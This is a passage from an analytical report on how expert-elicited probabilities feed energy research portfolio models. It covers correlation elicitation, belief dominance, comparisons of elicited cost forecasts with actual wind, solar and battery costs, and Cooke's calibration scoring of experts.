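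Causal stories can also distort the answers. Suppose projects A and B each have a 30% chance of success and could both use a new battery material. Half of A's successes would come from the material working, in which case B has an 80% chance. The other half would come from something only A's team did, in which case B has a 20% chance. B's chance given A's success is therefore 50%, and the correlation is 0.29. But an expert who is asked to suppose that A succeeds may immediately think of the material and give B's chance if the material works, which is 80% and implies a correlation of 0.71.

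Also asking for B's chance if A fails can expose this error. If B's chance is 30% overall and 80% when A succeeds, it can be only about 9% when A fails. The expert may find 9% much too low and reconsider the first answer. An interviewer can also ask for several ways A might succeed before asking about B.

In experiments, Ungeheuer and Weber (2017, *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*) found that when investors judge dependence, they pay attention to how often two shares move together, rather than to their correlation. This habit could badly mislead experts judging research projects, most of which may fail. Two independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, have the same result 90.5% of the time, nearly always because both fail. An expert who remembers these shared failures could think the projects are closely linked.

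Showing experts sample outcomes may help them judge correlations. In three experiments reported in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer asked people to choose between investments. Participants who read a description of the joint probabilities ignored the correlation, but those who saw outcomes drawn one at a time took it into account. An interviewer could similarly turn an expert's answers into simulated outcomes. For two projects that each have a 30% chance of success, the interviewer could show one set of 20 possible futures with a correlation of 0.5, in which both projects succeed about four times, and another set with the projects independent, in which both succeed about twice. The expert could then say which set looks more realistic.

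### Asking why projects would fail together

Asking about common causes avoids several of these difficulties. The expert names a condition that several projects depend on, gives the probability that it holds, and then gives each project's chance of success with and without it. An expert can do this without ever having thought about correlations. Ten projects and one condition take 21 numbers, compared with 45 correlations, and the implied correlations can't contradict each other. The answers also determine how likely several projects are to fail together, which correlations alone do not.

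Van Dorp (2003), in *Statistical Dependence Through Common Risk Factors*, applies this idea to project management risks. Werner and colleagues describe how to phrase the question when the common cause is the weather. If a task could finish at any time within a ten-day range, the analyst asks how wide the range would be if the expert knew whether it would rain. An answer of five days means the weather accounts for half the uncertainty. The analyst asks the same about the other tasks, and the answers determine how strongly rain makes the tasks run late together.

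A little experimental evidence suggests that people can reason well about separate causes. In a study by Zagorecki and Druzdzel that Werner and colleagues describe, participants learned from a simulation how three causes affected whether an imaginary rock showed anti-gravity. They answered more accurately when asked about one cause at a time, with the other two absent, than when asked for ordinary conditional probabilities. But they could run the simulation and see the results, whereas a scientist may never see what happens to a research field when one of its assumptions is false.

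Werner (2018), in *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty*, has experts first share what they know about how and why the quantities are related, and only then give probabilities. One application concerned future resistance to antibiotics and aimed to improve decisions about which new drugs to develop. Dependence affects the payoffs here because, if bacteria become resistant to two existing drugs at the same time, doctors lose both, and a new drug that works differently is worth more than would be estimated from two separate forecasts of resistance.

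This approach misses any causes that the experts don't think of. The National Research Council's chemicals panel called its 22 projects unrelated, even though they all needed companies to keep investing in American plants. If asked, the panel would probably have given correlations of zero. An interviewer might have done better by asking for the most likely reasons each project would fail, then looking for reasons that applied to more than one project.

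## From elicited numbers to an energy research budget

To divide an energy budget, a portfolio model needs cost forecasts, correlations and an estimate of what a cheaper technology would be worth once it competes with some technologies and complements others. Cheap batteries make solar power more valuable, for example, and better petrol engines make electric cars less valuable. Chan and Diaz Anadon therefore entered answers from Harvard's surveys into a model of the whole US energy system. They searched for the best way to divide a budget among six areas: energy storage, solar panels, bioenergy, vehicles, nuclear power and fossil fuels.

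### From cost forecasts to an allocation

Chan and Diaz Anadon fitted a smooth distribution to the three percentiles that experts gave for each technology's cost under each budget. They then interpolated between the budgets to get a cost distribution for any budget in the range. They linked the distributions using their own estimates of the correlations, then drew sets of possible costs for all 25 technologies.

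They entered each set of costs into MARKAL, a model that finds the cheapest combination of fuels and equipment to meet a country's energy needs over several decades. The US Department of Energy already used a version of it. MARKAL is slow, so they could run it only 1,200 times. To cover the range of possible costs with so few runs, they divided each distribution into slices of equal probability and sampled from every slice.

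Even so, 1,200 runs are far too few to test every possible budget separately. Chan and Diaz Anadon reused the same runs for all of them, with a technique called importance sampling. It works because the research budget doesn't change what solar panels at a given price are worth, only how likely that price is. If S is the benefit in a run, the expected benefit of a budget is approximately the average over all runs of

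S × (probability of the run's costs under that budget) / (probability of sampling those costs).

Suppose 10% of the runs have very cheap solar panels, but a certain budget would give such panels a 20% chance. Those runs then get double weight when the model evaluates that budget, and half weight when it evaluates a budget that gives the panels a 5% chance.

Chan and Diaz Anadon did this for eight funding levels in each of the six areas, or 8⁶ = 262,144 portfolios. They fitted a smooth surface to the results and used a computer to find its highest point for each total budget. They measured benefit as economic surplus in 2030, roughly the gain to energy consumers and producers. This measure leaves out most of the harm from pollution and climate change.

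### What the model recommended

The department spent about $2.1 billion on the six areas in 2009, while the experts whose answers went into the model recommended $5.3 billion. In the model, the larger budget raised the median surplus in 2030 by $29 billion a year and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 46 million tonnes. It also made the surplus harder to predict, because the results of the extra research are uncertain. The chance that emissions in 2050 would be below 6 billion tonnes rose from 9% to 66%.

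The table shows how the model would divide four budgets. The last two columns give the extra surplus in 2030 from one more dollar of annual research funding in each area.

| $ billion a year | Spent in 2009 | Total of 2.5 | Total of 5 | Total of 10 | Total of 15 | Extra dollar, at 2.5 | Extra dollar, at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.53 | $190 | $26 |
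| Solar | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.02 | $95 | $26 |
| Bioenergy | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.62 | 1.56 | $73 | $26 |
| Vehicles | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.80 | 2.89 | $31 | $20 |
| Nuclear | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.65 | 3.73 | $15 | $9 |
| Fossil | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.27 | $8 | $5 |

Storage and solar power gave the largest returns, and the priorities were very similar when Chan and Diaz Anadon minimised emissions instead. But the highest returns fall quickly as spending rises. Once the total budget reaches $5 billion, an extra dollar brings the same return in storage, solar power and bioenergy, and storage receives slightly less money under larger budgets. The result supports spending several hundred million dollars more on storage, but not making it the largest programme.

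Chan and Diaz Anadon conclude that the returns could justify a tenfold increase over the 2012 budget, to $15 billion a year. The 2012 budget was $1.8 billion, so the increase is closer to eightfold. At $15 billion, one more dollar of annual funding still adds about $2.10 to the surplus in 2030. This calculation leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes. It also relies on the experts' estimates for budgets ten times the size they recommended, where they had the least experience.

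The bottom of the range causes a different problem because the model could not give an area less than the smallest budget the experts had considered, which was about $1.25 billion for fossil energy. Half of the $2.5 billion budget therefore went to fossil energy, the area with the lowest return. The minimum also seems to be why Chan and Diaz Anadon list fossil energy among the areas that the department underfunds relative to the best allocation of $4 billion, so the listing is probably not a reason to spend more on it.

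The model also sets the budget only once. Díaz Anadón, Baker and Bosetti (2017) point out in *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions* that a model in which the funder can revise its spending later may favour different spending now, because it includes the value of keeping options open.

### One expert for each area

About 100 experts took part in the surveys, but the model used the answers of only six, one for each area. Chan and Diaz Anadon chose the expert in each area whose best estimates and ranges were closest to the average, and checked their choices with 23 people who had managed large technology programmes. This kept the model simple and meant that an expert believed each forecast in it.

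However, a representative expert is less uncertain than a group of experts who disagree. Suppose three experts expect solar electricity to cost 10, 15 and 20 cents, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3 cents. The middle expert, who is the representative one, gives a 5% chance that the cost will be below 10 cents. Averaging all three experts' probabilities gives 18%. If solar power sells widely only below 10 cents, solar research looks less than a third as promising when judged by the representative expert as when judged by the whole group. The experts in Harvard's surveys often disagreed widely, so the "wide uncertainty" that Chan and Diaz Anadon report is probably too narrow.

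The selection rule also ignored how far each expert thought extra money would lower costs, which is the judgment that matters most for a budget. Two experts might both expect 15 cents with the recommended budget, while one expects 14 cents with ten times the money and the other expects 8. The rule would treat both as representative, but their estimates would lead to very different allocations.

Each representative expert's budget recommendation also determined which budgets the model could consider, because the surveys used multiples of it. The fossil energy expert recommended $2.85 billion and the storage expert $100 million. Chan and Diaz Anadon did not consider these recommendations when choosing the experts.

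They present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method. Some of these problems would be easy to investigate because importance sampling reuses the old runs. An analyst could replace an average expert with an optimist or a pessimist without running MARKAL again. If storage still came first, the recommendation would be much more convincing.

### Keeping the disagreement

*Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) proposes a way to choose among portfolios without first deciding whom to believe. The funder keeps each group's probability distribution separate and calculates every portfolio's expected payoff under each distribution. One portfolio "belief dominates" another if it does at least as well under every distribution and better under at least one. The funder then discards every dominated portfolio.

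Suppose two experts value three portfolios as follows.

| Portfolio | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and solar | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Storage and nuclear | $6 million | $8 million | $7 million |
| Solar and biofuels | $5 million | $3 million | $4 million |

Both experts think the portfolio of solar and biofuels is the worst choice, so no weighting of their views could make it the best, and the funder can discard it. Both remaining portfolios include storage and exclude biofuels, so the funder should invest in storage and reject biofuels whichever expert is right. The funder then only has to decide whether to add solar or nuclear power.

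Averaging the experts' estimates gives a complete portfolio of storage and solar. But this result depends on how the experts are weighted, and storage and nuclear is the best choice if Expert 2's weight is more than 60%.

Belief dominance can also fail to help. If Expert 2 valued solar and biofuels at $8.1 million instead of $3 million, that portfolio would survive, because Expert 2 would rate it $0.1 million above its nearest rival. Expert 1 would still value it at less than half as much as storage and solar. No technology would be in all three portfolios or missing from all three, so the funder would not learn which technologies to fund or drop.

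### Which energy investments survived

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the UMass, Harvard and FEEM results. They considered low, medium and high research budgets for each of five technologies, which gives 243 portfolios. For each portfolio, they used an energy and climate model called GCAM to estimate the cost of limiting global warming to about 2°C plus the cost of the research.

Baker and colleagues report that 13 portfolios survived. All 13 had a high budget for bioelectricity, and none had a low budget for nuclear power. Solar power, biofuels and carbon capture each appeared at all three budget levels. Based on the costs they list, the number should be ten, because three of the 13 cost more than another surviving portfolio under every team's distribution. Removing those three doesn't change which investments are in all of the portfolios or in none.

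The same figures show how averaging can hide a disagreement. A high solar budget is best under the Harvard and FEEM distributions, but a low one is best when the three teams are given equal weight, because the choice of portfolio affects cost much more under the UMass distribution. The portfolio that is best under Harvard and FEEM costs $4.9 trillion more than the best one under UMass. This gap may come from that portfolio's low biofuels budget rather than its high solar budget. Under the UMass distribution, every surviving portfolio with a low biofuels budget costs at least $19 trillion, and all the others cost about $15 trillion or $16 trillion.

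Calculation error may explain part of this gap. Baker and colleagues also used importance sampling, with 1,000 runs of GCAM. It worked acceptably by the usual checks, with a few possible exceptions, including the UMass estimates of biofuel efficiency. An analyst should therefore run GCAM more times with those values before using them to set the solar budget.

Kanyako and colleagues then added disagreement about how much harm climate change will do. They combined the three teams' forecasts with three economic models of climate damage (DICE, FUND and PAGE) to make nine sets of beliefs. They also replaced the 2°C limit with a tax on carbon dioxide. Of the 243 portfolios, 16 survived with a tax of $125 per tonne, 37 with a $50 tax, and 56 with no climate policy. Weaker policies allow more warming, so the disagreement about damage matters more.

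A draft of the study, *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, gives the budgets in each of the 16 portfolios. The table compares them with the earlier results.

| Technology | Baker and colleagues, 2°C limit | Kanyako and colleagues, $125 tax |
|---|---|---|
| Bioelectricity | High in all | High in all |
| Solar | Low, medium or high | High in all |
| Nuclear | Medium or high | Low, medium or high |
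| Biofuels | Low, medium or high | Low, medium or high |
| Carbon capture | Low, medium or high | Low, medium or high |

Both studies used the same interviews, but only the result for bioelectricity stayed the same. Solar power was one of the most disputed investments in the earlier study, but was in every portfolio at the highest level in the later one. The later results also no longer supported at least a medium budget for nuclear power. An investment that is "robust" to disagreement among experts may still depend on the climate policy and the economic model.

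The draft also shows that the disagreement about nuclear power comes from the choice of damage model. With the $125 tax, the best nuclear budget is almost always high under DICE and medium under the other two damage models, whichever team's cost forecasts the analyst uses. The tax keeps warming below 2.5°C, and at those temperatures DICE predicts the most damage of the three, while FUND predicts that warming is beneficial overall. More interviews with nuclear engineers would therefore do little to settle the nuclear budget, while research on the harm from moderate warming would do more.

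Neither study could test Chan and Diaz Anadon's first choice, energy storage, because it was not among the five technologies that they compared.

### The government's own models

The Department of Energy had commissioned its own portfolio model, the Stochastic Energy Deployment System, while the university teams were conducting their surveys. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) led its development between 2007 and 2011, with five other national laboratories and a software company. *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* (Milford, Henrion and colleagues, 2021) describes the model.

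Its interviewers asked 167 experts about 36 technologies, assuming departmental funding of zero, the planned amount or double that amount. The experts first gave the probability that the research would produce an appreciable advance, then a distribution for the size of the advance if it happened. This separates two uncertainties that a single cost distribution combines. For example, an expert can think that a project will probably fail but would halve the cost if it worked.

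The model averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights, and its early versions treated all the uncertainties as independent. It ran 100 random samples in a few minutes, much faster than MARKAL, so that managers could try out budgets themselves.

The department's analysts generally received the model well, but Milford and colleagues describe it as still in development at the time and do not report that it changed any budget. The team found that officials often could not interpret the statistical charts, even after a short introduction, and that explaining them took up time meant for the findings. The team never published the experts' answers, because it regarded the interviews as a first experiment, so outside researchers could not compare the answers with the Harvard, UMass and FEEM results.

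At a December 2010 workshop at the department, researchers and officials had already discussed how to make such work more useful. Their priorities included regular meetings with decision makers and a permanent organisation to coordinate the research, according to Baker, Bosetti and Diaz Anadon in *Energy Policy Special Issue on Defining Robust Energy R&D Portfolios*.

NREL held another workshop in 2019 to plan a new framework. *Workshop Report on Methods for R&D Portfolio Analysis and Evaluation* (Bush, Hanes and colleagues, 2020) records that the participants favoured discarding any strategy that another beats in every scenario, which is the same idea as belief dominance. They also advised showing decision makers several good portfolios instead of a single best one. They thought two decision stages were enough, because each further stage makes the calculation much harder and adds little.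 Dependence remained difficult to handle, and the participants considered conditional probabilities especially hard to elicit. They suggested asking how much more likely one event is than another, but wanted this tested first.

The laboratory later developed Tyche, a free software tool that combines expert judgments with engineering models of cost. One of its developers explains in *How Tyche Informs Strategic Energy Investments* (Daugherty, 2023) that they designed it to inform funding decisions, not to make them. NLR's *Technology Characterization and Evaluation* (2025), published under the laboratory's new name, presents two case studies. One examined whether to fund research on thinner silicon wafers for solar panels or on reducing the silicon wasted when sawing them, and the other compared five biofuel refinery designs. Both divide money within a single technology, and neither is a federal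 budget decision. The department now has a working tool, but there is no public evidence that elicited probabilities have determined how it divides money between technologies.

### Averaging or keeping experts apart

Averaging requires the funder to choose a weight for each expert or group, but it ranks every portfolio, however much the experts disagree. The ranking is of little use if it depends on weights that nobody can defend. In Baker and colleagues' results, equal weights favour a low solar budget. If Harvard and FEEM count equally, the best choice switches to a high solar budget once the weight on UMass falls below about 17%. A funder who weighted the teams by number of experts could easily give UMass less than that, because it had far fewer solar experts than FEEM.

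An average can also rank one portfolio first when the best portfolios are nearly equal. With equal weights, the expected costs of the best three are within 0.2% of each other. One has a medium solar budget and the other two have low ones, and one has a high biofuels budget and the other two have medium ones. A funder should not attach much importance to those budget differences.

Belief dominance doesn't need weights, but the funder has to decide which beliefs are plausible enough to include. One eccentric expert can prevent a bad portfolio from being ruled out. The method also rules out fewer portfolios as the number of experts grows. If each expert's preference between two portfolios were an independent coin flip, three experts would all prefer the same one 25% of the time, and nine experts would do so only 0.4% of the time. Real experts agree more often than that, but with dozens of them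 the method might rule out almost nothing.

Baker and colleagues avoided this by averaging the experts' estimates within each team before comparing the teams. That removed the disagreement within teams, which was usually larger than the disagreement between teams. Comparing optimists and pessimists on the same team would have been a better test of whether an investment was robust.

A funder could combine the two approaches by starting with belief dominance, committing money to whatever is in every surviving portfolio, and then using weights or further research to settle the rest. The funder could also shorten the list by comparing the size of the possible losses. In their draft, Kanyako and colleagues scored each of the 16 surviving portfolios from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best under each of the nine sets of beliefs. Eight portfolios never scored below 0.7. That cut-off is arbitrary,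 but officials could agree on one without agreeing on which experts to trust.

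## Elicited energy costs compared with what happened

Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts that energy portfolio models rely on. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared elicited forecasts with actual costs in 2019 and with the forecasts that simple statistical models would have given. Two of them, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon, had spent years on energy elicitations, so they had no obvious wish to see the experts do badly.

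The team's database covered 32 technologies and included 25 sets of elicitation results from 2007 to 2016, but only six technologies had both elicited forecasts and observed costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary, lists the six as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

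### Experts and simple models

Some of the four models used Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to how much of it companies have ever produced:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b).

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate. With a 20% learning rate, a solar panel that costs $1 will cost 80 cents after one doubling and 64 cents after two. The other models used Moore's law, which assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two laws give the same central forecast if cumulative production also grows by a fixed percentage each year. Both extend the past trend and require no knowledge of how a solar panel works.

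The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost, although some of the experts' ranges did contain it. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

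Wide ranges can make a method look good without being useful. A range from 1 cent to $1, for example, would almost certainly contain the cost of a kilowatt-hour of solar electricity. When Meng and colleagues made forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so the medians are the fairer comparison. But the evidence from the medians is also thin, because if the two methods were equally good, the models' medians would still come closer for at least five of six technologies about 11% of the time. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

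Both methods were usually too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost in 2019.

### Wind power

Wind power allows a more detailed check because the same researchers surveyed experts in 2015 and 2020. In 2015, the experts' best guess was that the cost of wind electricity would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm (Berkeley Lab, 2016).

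In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared these forecasts with published estimates of actual costs. Onshore costs fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, and offshore costs by 28% to 49%. In five years, costs had fallen by about as much as the experts expected in sixteen, or by more. Each expert had also given a low-cost forecast, judging that there was a 10% chance of the cost being lower. Actual costs fell faster than the vast majority of experts had predicted even in their low-cost forecasts.

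The researchers had told the experts to ignore interest rates and the prices of materials such as steel, both of which then fell. But these falls explain only a small part of the gap between estimated and actual costs, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues suggest that experts also underestimated how much prices would be pushed down when governments replaced fixed payments with auctions, and how quickly offshore construction would become an established industry.

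The experts had correctly identified larger turbines as the most important source of savings. They were wrong about the speed.

| Typical turbine capacity (megawatts) | 2014 | Forecast for 2030 | Actual in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, North America (US only for 2019) | 1.9 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Onshore, Europe | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| Offshore, Europe | 3.4 | 11 | 7.0 |

Turbines achieved 44% to 48% of the expected growth in the first 31% of the time.

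A learning curve would have predicted onshore wind costs no better than the experts did. Onshore costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% for each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecasts were in line with that. From 2014 to 2019, costs fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. For offshore wind, a learning curve would probably have done worse than the experts. Some studies found that offshore costs had risen significantly between 2000 and 2014, so an analyst who extended the trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to start falling.

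The 140 experts in the 2020 survey gave median estimates of the cost in 2050 that were 43% lower for onshore wind than in the 2015 survey, 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% lower for floating ones. But they expected costs to fall from then on by roughly the same percentage as the 2015 experts had. If wind power costs $100 and an expert expects a 40% fall, the forecast is $60. If the cost then drops to $60 and the expert again expects a 40% fall, the new forecast is $36, although the expert's view of the pace of progress hasn't changed.

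The 2020 forecasts for onshore wind imply a learning rate of about 13%, close to the long-run average and far below the rate over the previous five years. The experts may have been right to treat those years as exceptional, but their forecasts are for 2035 and 2050, so it is too early to tell.

Wiser and colleagues also found that the experts whose 2015 forecasts were more accurate had been more optimistic and had given wider ranges. Optimists were bound to look like better forecasters after costs fell so steeply, so this is weak evidence that they would be better next time.

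### Errors in the same direction

Meng and colleagues think the shared underestimate of progress probably came from changes across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. Low-interest loans and climate policies, for example, help both solar panels and wind farms, so if one technology beats its forecast, the others are more likely to beat theirs. Errors in the same direction are therefore evidence that the forecast errors are correlated.

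In the wind survey, both onshore and offshore costs fell below the typical low-cost forecast. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of both doing so would be 1% if they were independent and 10% if they always moved together. Both probabilities are low, so the ranges were probably too narrow, but the result is much less surprising if the costs are dependent.

One decade of results can't show how much of the error came from dependence and how much from persistent pessimism. All six technologies faced much the same policies and financial conditions, and some are closely related, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. The distinction matters to a funder because lowering every cost forecast would correct the pessimism but not remove the dependence. The next shock to interest rates or climate policy could still make every technology more expensive than expected.

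Shared errors also limit how much pooling can improve forecasts. Suppose the experts all overlook something that makes their forecasts 20% too high on average, and each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 20%. Averaging 16 experts reduces the standard deviation of the independent errors to 5%, but the pooled forecast is still 20% too high on average. Adding the statistical models to the average would not remove this bias, since their errors were mostly in the same direction.

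A portfolio model that treats cost errors as independent will underestimate the uncertainty of the portfolio as a whole. Meng and colleagues recommend that future forecasts account for correlations between technologies.

### Newer checks

The evidence has not changed much since 2021. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, still describe the comparisons between experts and models as initial and call for a larger dataset. They also note that forecasters have been too optimistic about some technologies, including nuclear power and bioenergy with carbon capture.

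Forecasts of battery costs have also been too pessimistic. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. A single curve drawn through those forecasts puts battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a level that market prices reached in 2024. This is a looser test than the wind surveys because the forecasts vary widely around the curve, but that is unlikely to explain an error of 26 years. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 collection of cost data, notes that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

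In the battery study's preferred learning curve, the price falls 28% with each doubling of production and reaches $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. A fall from $100 to $27 takes only four doublings. At the 60% annual growth reported in the study, production doubles about every 18 months, so the price would reach $27 in about six years. The 2050 forecast therefore seems to assume that growth will slow sharply, and the timing of that slowdown is a matter of judgment.

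It is unclear why experts would be too pessimistic about their own field, since motivational bias should make them too optimistic. Trancik and colleagues suggest that experts may dwell on obstacles they know well, or find it hard to imagine how small improvements add up. For example, a cost that falls by 7% a year falls by 77% in 20 years. Experts may also worry about their reputations. Gambhir, who has studied cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

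### The case for keeping elicitation

Meng and colleagues could compare experts with models only for technologies with past cost data, which excludes the technologies for which a funder most needs experts. A laboratory prototype, for example, has no price history from which to estimate a learning rate. The results are therefore a good reason to consult a learning curve for solar panels, but they provide little evidence about who should forecast the cost of a new kind of reactor.

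The horizons were also short. The forecasts that Meng and colleagues checked extended ten years at most, and Wiser and colleagues had only five years of results for a survey that included forecasts for 2050. Costs in 2030 will provide a better test. The models' forecasts for that year are lower than the experts' for modular technologies, which companies build from many small standard units, and higher for less modular ones. If the experts prove too pessimistic about the first group and too optimistic about the second, the case for the models will be much stronger.

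Forecasting with models still requires judgment. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysis equipment, found that equally defensible learning models can give very different forecasts with the same learning rate. Suppose companies have built 8 gigawatts of electrolysers, including 1 gigawatt of a new type, and then add 7 gigawatts of the new type. If producers learn only from their own type, its capacity has doubled three times, and a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 49%. If they learn equally from all types, capacity has not quite doubled, and the cost falls by only 18%.

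Many of the experts forecast costs for research budgets that governments never adopted, but this probably doesn't explain their large errors. It can't excuse the wind forecasts, which did not depend on a stated budget. In the nuclear surveys, doubling the research budget lowered the forecast cost by only about 6%, and at that rate it would take a budget more than 50 times as large to lower it by 30%. Subsidies for buyers are a better excuse, since they can lower costs without any change in the research budget.

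More seriously for a funder, these comparisons don't test the effect of research. Suppose an expert forecasts that solar electricity will cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour with a small research budget and 8 cents with a large one. The government chooses the small budget and the cost falls to 5 cents. The expert was badly wrong about the cost but may have been right that the larger budget would lower it by 2 cents, and nobody can check this because the government didn't choose the larger budget.

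The error in the cost still affects the payoff, because it changes how many people will buy solar panels.

### Briefing the experts

One proposed solution is a hybrid elicitation, in which technical experts and people who understand policy and technology adoption contribute to the forecast in turn. The technical experts might know how large a turbine can get, while the others might know that governments are about to introduce auctions. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

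Wider ranges would have helped in 2015, but the wind experts' central estimates were wrong too. A briefing that makes experts less certain may not move their best guesses in the right direction. Only a comparison with later costs could show whether it does.

Trancik and colleagues propose two other hybrids. An interviewer could show experts graphs of how improvements accumulate over time, to counter their tendency to underestimate them. Or the interviewer could ask scientists only about their own subject and use an engineering model to estimate the cost. For example, a chemist who studies how materials absorb carbon dioxide could forecast how much energy a capture system will need, and the model would convert the answer into dollars. The person who builds the model, rather than the chemist, would then have to predict the price of steel.

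### Rating the technology instead of forecasting its cost

In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) ask experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much builders must customise it for each site, rather than to estimate its future cost. The researchers then give it the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. For example, the costs of solar panels, which are simple and nearly the same everywhere, have fallen quickly, while those of nuclear plants, which are complex and often differ from site to site, have not.

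Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, has too short a history for an ordinary learning curve, so the researchers estimated the cost of each component separately. Renewable Carbon News' *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped* explains that some components, such as compressors, are mature and can't become much cheaper. Suppose a plant costs $1,000, of which $600 is for new equipment with a 20% learning rate and $400 is for mature parts whose price stays the same. After five doublings the plant costs about $597, whereas applying the 20% rate to the whole plant would give about $328.

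The table gives the results for three processes, once the world has built enough capacity to capture a billion tonnes a year.

| Process | Cost per tonne removed | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid solvent | $341 | $226–$544 |
| Solid sorbent | $374 | $281–$579 |
| Calcium oxide weathering | $371 | $230–$835 |

The central estimates are within $33 of each other, but each range spans about $300 or more. Sievert and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet predict which process will win, and that it is crucial to pursue all of them.

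Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, first checked their method against technologies whose costs were already known. They report an overlap with past costs of 83% to 100% for concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels. This is encouraging, but it covers only three technologies. Such a check can also make the method look more accurate than it is if the people rating solar panels already know how cheap the panels have become.

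Mueller and colleagues applied the same ratings to geothermal power. Conventional geothermal plants need natural hot water and permeable rock. Using cost data from 206 plants, they estimated that costs had risen by 20% with each doubling of global capacity, with a 90% range of 2.6% to 41.2%. Developers had used the best sites first, and lessons from one site were often little help at the next.

Companies hope two newer designs will avoid these problems. Enhanced systems fracture the rock, while closed-loop systems circulate fluid through sealed wells. Experts rated the older design and both newer ones on complexity and customisation, with higher scores meaning more of each.

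| Geothermal system | Complexity | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new designs need about as much customisation as conventional plants, or slightly less, but are more complex. Mueller and colleagues therefore don't expect the cost of these designs to fall rapidly worldwide. They are more hopeful about the United States, where uniform geology and an experienced oil and gas industry helped make conventional plants about 18% cheaper with each doubling of national capacity.

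This contradicts the International Energy Agency's 2024 geothermal report, which used ordinary expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. If that projection proves too optimistic, the error will be in the opposite direction from experts' forecasts for wind, which were too pessimistic. Mueller and colleagues describe their approach as more accurate than expert elicitation, but their ratings are also expert judgments, and there are no cost data yet from the new designs to test them.

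The disagreement also depends on which plants one counts. At a 20% learning rate, capacity must double about seven times for costs to fall by 80%. For the geothermal industry as a whole, that would mean growing almost 150-fold by 2035, which is hardly credible. The new designs are starting from very few plants, so they could double their own capacity seven times much more easily. But their costs would fall by 80% only if builders learn as quickly from each new plant as a 20% rate assumes, and the ratings give some reason to doubt that they will.

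## Scoring experts on test questions

The wind researchers had to wait five years after the survey to find out which of their experts had forecast well. A funder dividing a budget this year needs to know sooner. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed asking experts some test questions along with the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them. Cooke calls this the classical model. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), he counts 107 such panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 test questions. Their subjects have included volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets.

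### From percentiles to weights

For every question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the range. The analyst counts how many actually do, then measures the mismatch with a formula from *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical guide to the method:

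2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share expected to fall there if the expert is well calibrated. An interval that contains no true values adds zero to the sum.

Suppose that, out of ten true values, two fall below an expert's range, three in each middle interval and two above the range. The mismatch is

20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 6.2.

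The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts usually approximate it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.10 here. With twenty questions and the same proportions, the mismatch doubles to 12.4 and the score falls to about 0.006. The expert's ranges are no worse, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the same proportions over twenty questions.

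| Share of true values in each interval | Score with 10 questions | Score with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% | 0.10 | 0.006 |
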